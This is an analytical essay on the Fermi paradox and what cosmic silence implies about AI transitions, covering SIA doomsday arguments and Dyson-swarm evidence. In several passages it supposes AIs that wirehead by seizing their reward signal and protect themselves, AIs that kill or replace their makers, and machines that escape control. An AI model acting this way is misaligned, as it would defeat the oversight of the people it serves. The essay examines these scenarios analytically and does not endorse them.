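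Alternatively, the AIs might survive but want very little. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggests an AI that "wireheads", meaning it takes control of its reward signal and keeps it at the maximum. This might take no more than the resources of one planetary system. But an AI that wanted its reward to last for billions of years would have a reason to protect itself, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that it could do so with few resources by placing copies around other stars. These copies could be too small for a telescope to detect, so modest goals could explain why we see no waste heat, but they explain the absence of probes less well.

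Modest goals would also have to be nearly universal. That is more plausible for machines than for alien cultures if something about building capable AI leads to such goals no matter who builds it. Wireheading would then be like a law of nature, requiring no agreement between civilizations. Nobody has shown that such a law exists. If it does, it would probably also affect AIs that serve their makers.

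Finally, the AIs may be spreading so fast that we can't see them coming, as in the grabby aliens model. At 99.9% of the speed of light, a front crossing the Galaxy would arrive only about 100 years after the first light from it. A commenter on the essay objected that if such expansions were common, most civilizations that saw an empty sky would have lived much earlier in the universe's history, before it filled up. This objection depends on the same disputed choice of reference class as the argument from our early date.

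The reply from speed seems to me the strongest of the three, because it needs no coincidence in how AIs behave.

It reduces the number of expansions we could see, so we can infer less from an empty sky about any kind of AI, but it doesn't make takeovers more likely.

### Why there may be nobody in view

All of these replies are unnecessary if N is small to begin with. Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy at about even before taking the silence into account, and their reasons lie mostly in the origin of life. The chance that life begins on a suitable planet depends on three things:

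- how long the right conditions last, which could be anything from ten million to ten billion years
- how much suitable material the planet has, which is uncertain by 20 powers of ten or more
- how often life starts in a given amount of that material, which is far more uncertain still

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" takes the combined uncertainty to be at least 200 powers of ten. Its model uses a middle estimate of life starting once per habitable planet, which is generous, but the true rate could easily be 50 powers of ten higher or lower. The average number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy is 27 million because a few very favourable cases dominate it, while the median is only 0.32. Even with every factor except the rate at which life starts set to the most optimistic value in the literature, the expected number still has a 41% chance of being below one.

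Their N differs from the one in the formula above because it counts only the detectable civilizations in the Milky Way at one time. A search for waste heat may cover 100,000 galaxies and include every civilization that ever started expanding in them, so the number in view could be large even if our Galaxy has no others. But the same model gives a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, in which case we could not learn from any survey how AI transitions usually end.

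Sandberg and colleagues also calculate how much the silence should change our estimate of each factor. The least certain estimates change most. The median estimate for the share of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on which evidence they include, while the median estimate for the lifetime of a civilization falls by a factor of two at most. They conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct.

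A small example shows why. Suppose that the average number in view is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1,000, and that q is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The four combinations start with a probability of 25% each, and give these chances of an empty sky:

| Average number in view | q | Chance of an empty sky | Probability after seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 99.9% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | Nearly 100% | 42% |
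| 1,000 | 10% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 37% | 16% |

Silence raises the probability that civilizations are rare from 50% to 84%, but it raises the probability that they seldom expand only from 50% to 58%, because rarity already explains most of the silence.

According to the paper, this result fails if the uncertainty about the past steps shrinks to less than seven powers of ten, or if the share of intelligent species that become detectable is itself extremely uncertain. The second condition matters for AI because that share ranges only from 1% to 100% in the model. Someone who thinks AI might plausibly silence all but one civilization in a billion would need a much wider range, and would then have to treat the empty sky as stronger evidence that it does.

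According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), the logic of the Great Filter implies that discovering ancient life on Mars would rule out many early candidates for the filter and make a filter in our future more likely. The Martian life would need to have started independently of life on Earth, since meteorites can carry material between the two planets. Such a discovery could change what the silence implies about AI more than another telescope search that finds nothing.

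### Grace's argument that the filter lies ahead

Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion by adding the self-indication assumption (SIA). Under SIA, you reason as if you were picked at random from all possible observers, so a hypothesis becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers it puts in your position.

Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* illustrates this with a standard puzzle. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. According to SIA, someone who wakes in one of the rooms should favour tails by 100 to 1. If they then learn that their room is one of the first ten, the odds return to even, because both worlds contain ten people who would learn this.

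Grace applies the principle to the filter. Far more planets reach our stage if the hard steps come late than if they come early, so a late filter means more observers in our position. Our existence at this stage then favours a late filter. In the example above, SIA multiplies the probability of each row by the number of civilizations in it. The last row is initially less likely than the first two but contains 100,000 times as many civilizations, so the probability that q is only 0.1% rises from 58% to more than 99.99%.

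Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, worked out the effect for civilizations that spread between galaxies. They allow the number of civilizations at our stage to vary over many powers of ten, with each power equally likely. Under SIA, the probability of each value of q then changes according to

P(q) → P(q) / q

The probabilities are rescaled so that they still total 1. Someone who began with even odds between 10% and 0.1% would end up at 100 to 1 in favour of 0.1%. If a civilization must survive several independent dangers before it can expand, the same correction applies to its chance of surviving each one. No single harmless explanation, such as a lack of interest in travel, can account for the whole effect.

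In this model, surveys don't change q, whether or not they find anyone. They show how many expanding civilizations there are, but the number of civilizations at our stage is so uncertain that it can always be adjusted to fit any result. The estimate would recover only if humanity began to expand, which would be too late to serve as a warning.

The model can also be tested against the speed at which civilizations could expand. SIA favours slow expansion because slow fronts leave more room for civilizations like ours. Under SIA, a person who gave even odds to top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light should become about 99.9% confident in the slower one. If engineers find that much faster probes are practical, Olson and Ord would count that against the whole line of reasoning, including its pessimism about survival.

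Even if Grace is right, her argument makes only some kinds of AI disaster more likely. By Hanson's reasoning, an AI that replaces its makers and spreads is still an expansion, so it counts toward q. SIA makes a small q more probable, which raises the probability of AI that destroys everyone including itself, or that kills its makers and never spreads. It gives no extra reason to fear an AI that would fill the Galaxy.

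### Objections to Grace's argument

Many philosophers distrust SIA because of an example that Nick Bostrom called the presumptuous philosopher. In it, physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already favours the theory with more observers by a trillion to one.

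In her thesis, whose abstract appears in Synthetic Zero's *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), Grace compares three principles of this kind and notes that at most one can be correct. Two always imply that we have underestimated the risk of extinction. The third, the self-sampling assumption, gives different answers for some values of the model's parameters.

In *SIA won't doom you*, Stuart Armstrong objected that the result depends on the starting probabilities. He imagined two worlds with an early filter and two with a late one. In each pair, one world had twice as many civilizations at our stage as the other. If all four worlds start out equally likely, SIA favours the more populous world in each pair, but the chance of a late filter stays at one half. With other starting probabilities, SIA raised the chance of an early filter from 10% to 12%.

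Grace replied that Armstrong's argument works only because he made the early-filter worlds bigger to compensate. In a universe of a given size, a later filter always leaves more civilizations at our stage. Her reply seems right, since we have no reason to expect universes with early filters to contain more planets. Armstrong's other point, that we should count only civilizations that appear at about our date, changes little if the filter has worked in much the same way over time. Armstrong himself expected SIA to increase the chance of doom a little.

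Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, makes a more damaging objection. A civilization that filled many galaxies could use a little of its computing power to simulate earlier civilizations, and the simulated people would have the same experiences as we do. They might outnumber the inhabitants of all the planets at our stage by a trillion to one. SIA would then favour worlds in which some civilizations expand, and would imply that we are probably living in one of their simulations. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* also finds that SIA no longer implies doom once the model includes simulations.

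Xu doesn't endorse SIA but points out what it implies. Anyone who dislikes the conclusion about simulations can reject SIA, but must then give up Grace's argument too. One could accept SIA and deny that simulated people have experiences, but one would have to be nearly certain of this, because even a small chance of being wrong adds a vast number of observers.

*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* considers what we should do, whatever we believe. If nobody ever leaves their own solar system, civilizations like ours may be very common, and our decisions are in effect made on a huge number of planets at once. But each of those decisions affects only one solar system. For somebody who cares about the total amount of good, the larger number of decisions roughly offsets the smaller reach of each. The paper concludes that such a person should set priorities by their ordinary estimates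 of which futures are likely. For AI, that means relying on evidence about AI.

### What each detection would favour

A discovery would end the argument about whether anyone else exists, but most discoveries would leave several of the possible outcomes open:

| Detection | Outcomes it would favour | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A galaxy full of warm swarms | Expansion, by makers with AI to help them or by AI that replaced them | Who is in charge |
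| One swarm around one star | Survivors who stay at home, or an expansion that has only just begun | Who is in charge, and whether they will spread |
| A decayed swarm | Extinction with no machine successor | The cause, and whether the owners simply moved away |
| A polluted planet with no radio signals | A civilization near our own stage if the gases are short-lived; extinction or cleaner industry if only long-lived gases remain | Whether it has built AI, or AI ended it |
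| A probe in the solar system | Expansion that uses little energy | Whether its makers are still alive, and whether they sent it |

A warm galaxy or a probe would show that at least one civilization, or its machines, had got past the stage at which Garrett expects civilizations to fail. Ellery argues that a self-replicating probe needs an AI capable enough to run it but constrained enough to do no harm. If every civilization insisted on both, a probe would suggest that somebody had learned to control such machines, but an AI that had escaped control could equally have launched it.

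A decayed swarm would fit Garrett's account poorly. Building a swarm takes so much automation that its owners would probably have been through their AI transition long before, and something would have survived it for long enough to enclose a star. A planet whose industry had stopped at about our level would be much better evidence for an early end.

The most worrying discovery would be a living civilization much like our own. From a warm galaxy we could estimate roughly how often civilizations expand overall, which is N times q, but not N or q separately. Counting civilizations that have not yet had their AI transition would help us separate them. Suppose a planet shows industrial pollution for 200 years before its transition, and we found one such planet in our Galaxy. Unless we had been very lucky, about one new civilization would have to arise there every 200 years, or 50 million in ten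 billion years. If none of them had visibly filled the Galaxy, q could be no higher than about 1 in 17 million.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that if sensitive searches found nothing on the Moon, on asteroids or in stable orbits, where probes should last, this would strengthen the case that few civilizations ever develop machines that can run industry in space by themselves.

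### Why heat cannot show who is in charge

Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if AI serves its makers) / (chance of the evidence if AI replaced them)

Astronomers can learn only a Dyson swarm's power and temperature from its waste heat. AIs from successful and failed transitions must obey the same energy balance, and both would have reason to collect energy and use material well. If they would build the same swarms, the likelihood ratio is 1, and detecting a swarm would not change the odds that its builders' transition failed.

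A swarm's temperature might slightly shift the odds on whether its makers or their AIs are in charge. People with bodies like ours need surroundings at around 300 K, while machines can work in much colder places. Suppose half the civilizations still run by their makers would build swarms at 250 to 350 K, but only a quarter of AIs that had replaced their makers would. Finding a swarm in that range would then change even odds to 2 to 1 in favour of the makers. But the best temperature for a swarm made from limited material may fall in the same range whoever lives there, and makers who had copied their minds into computers would not need the warmth.

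A better clue would be something that uses energy and benefits only living things. If a nearly complete swarm left a gap that let starlight reach one planet, and that planet's air showed signs of life, whoever ran the swarm would be giving up energy to keep that life going. Garrett's superintelligence, which sees its makers as a waste of energy and space, would have no reason to do this, but an AI that kept a few of its makers as specimens might.
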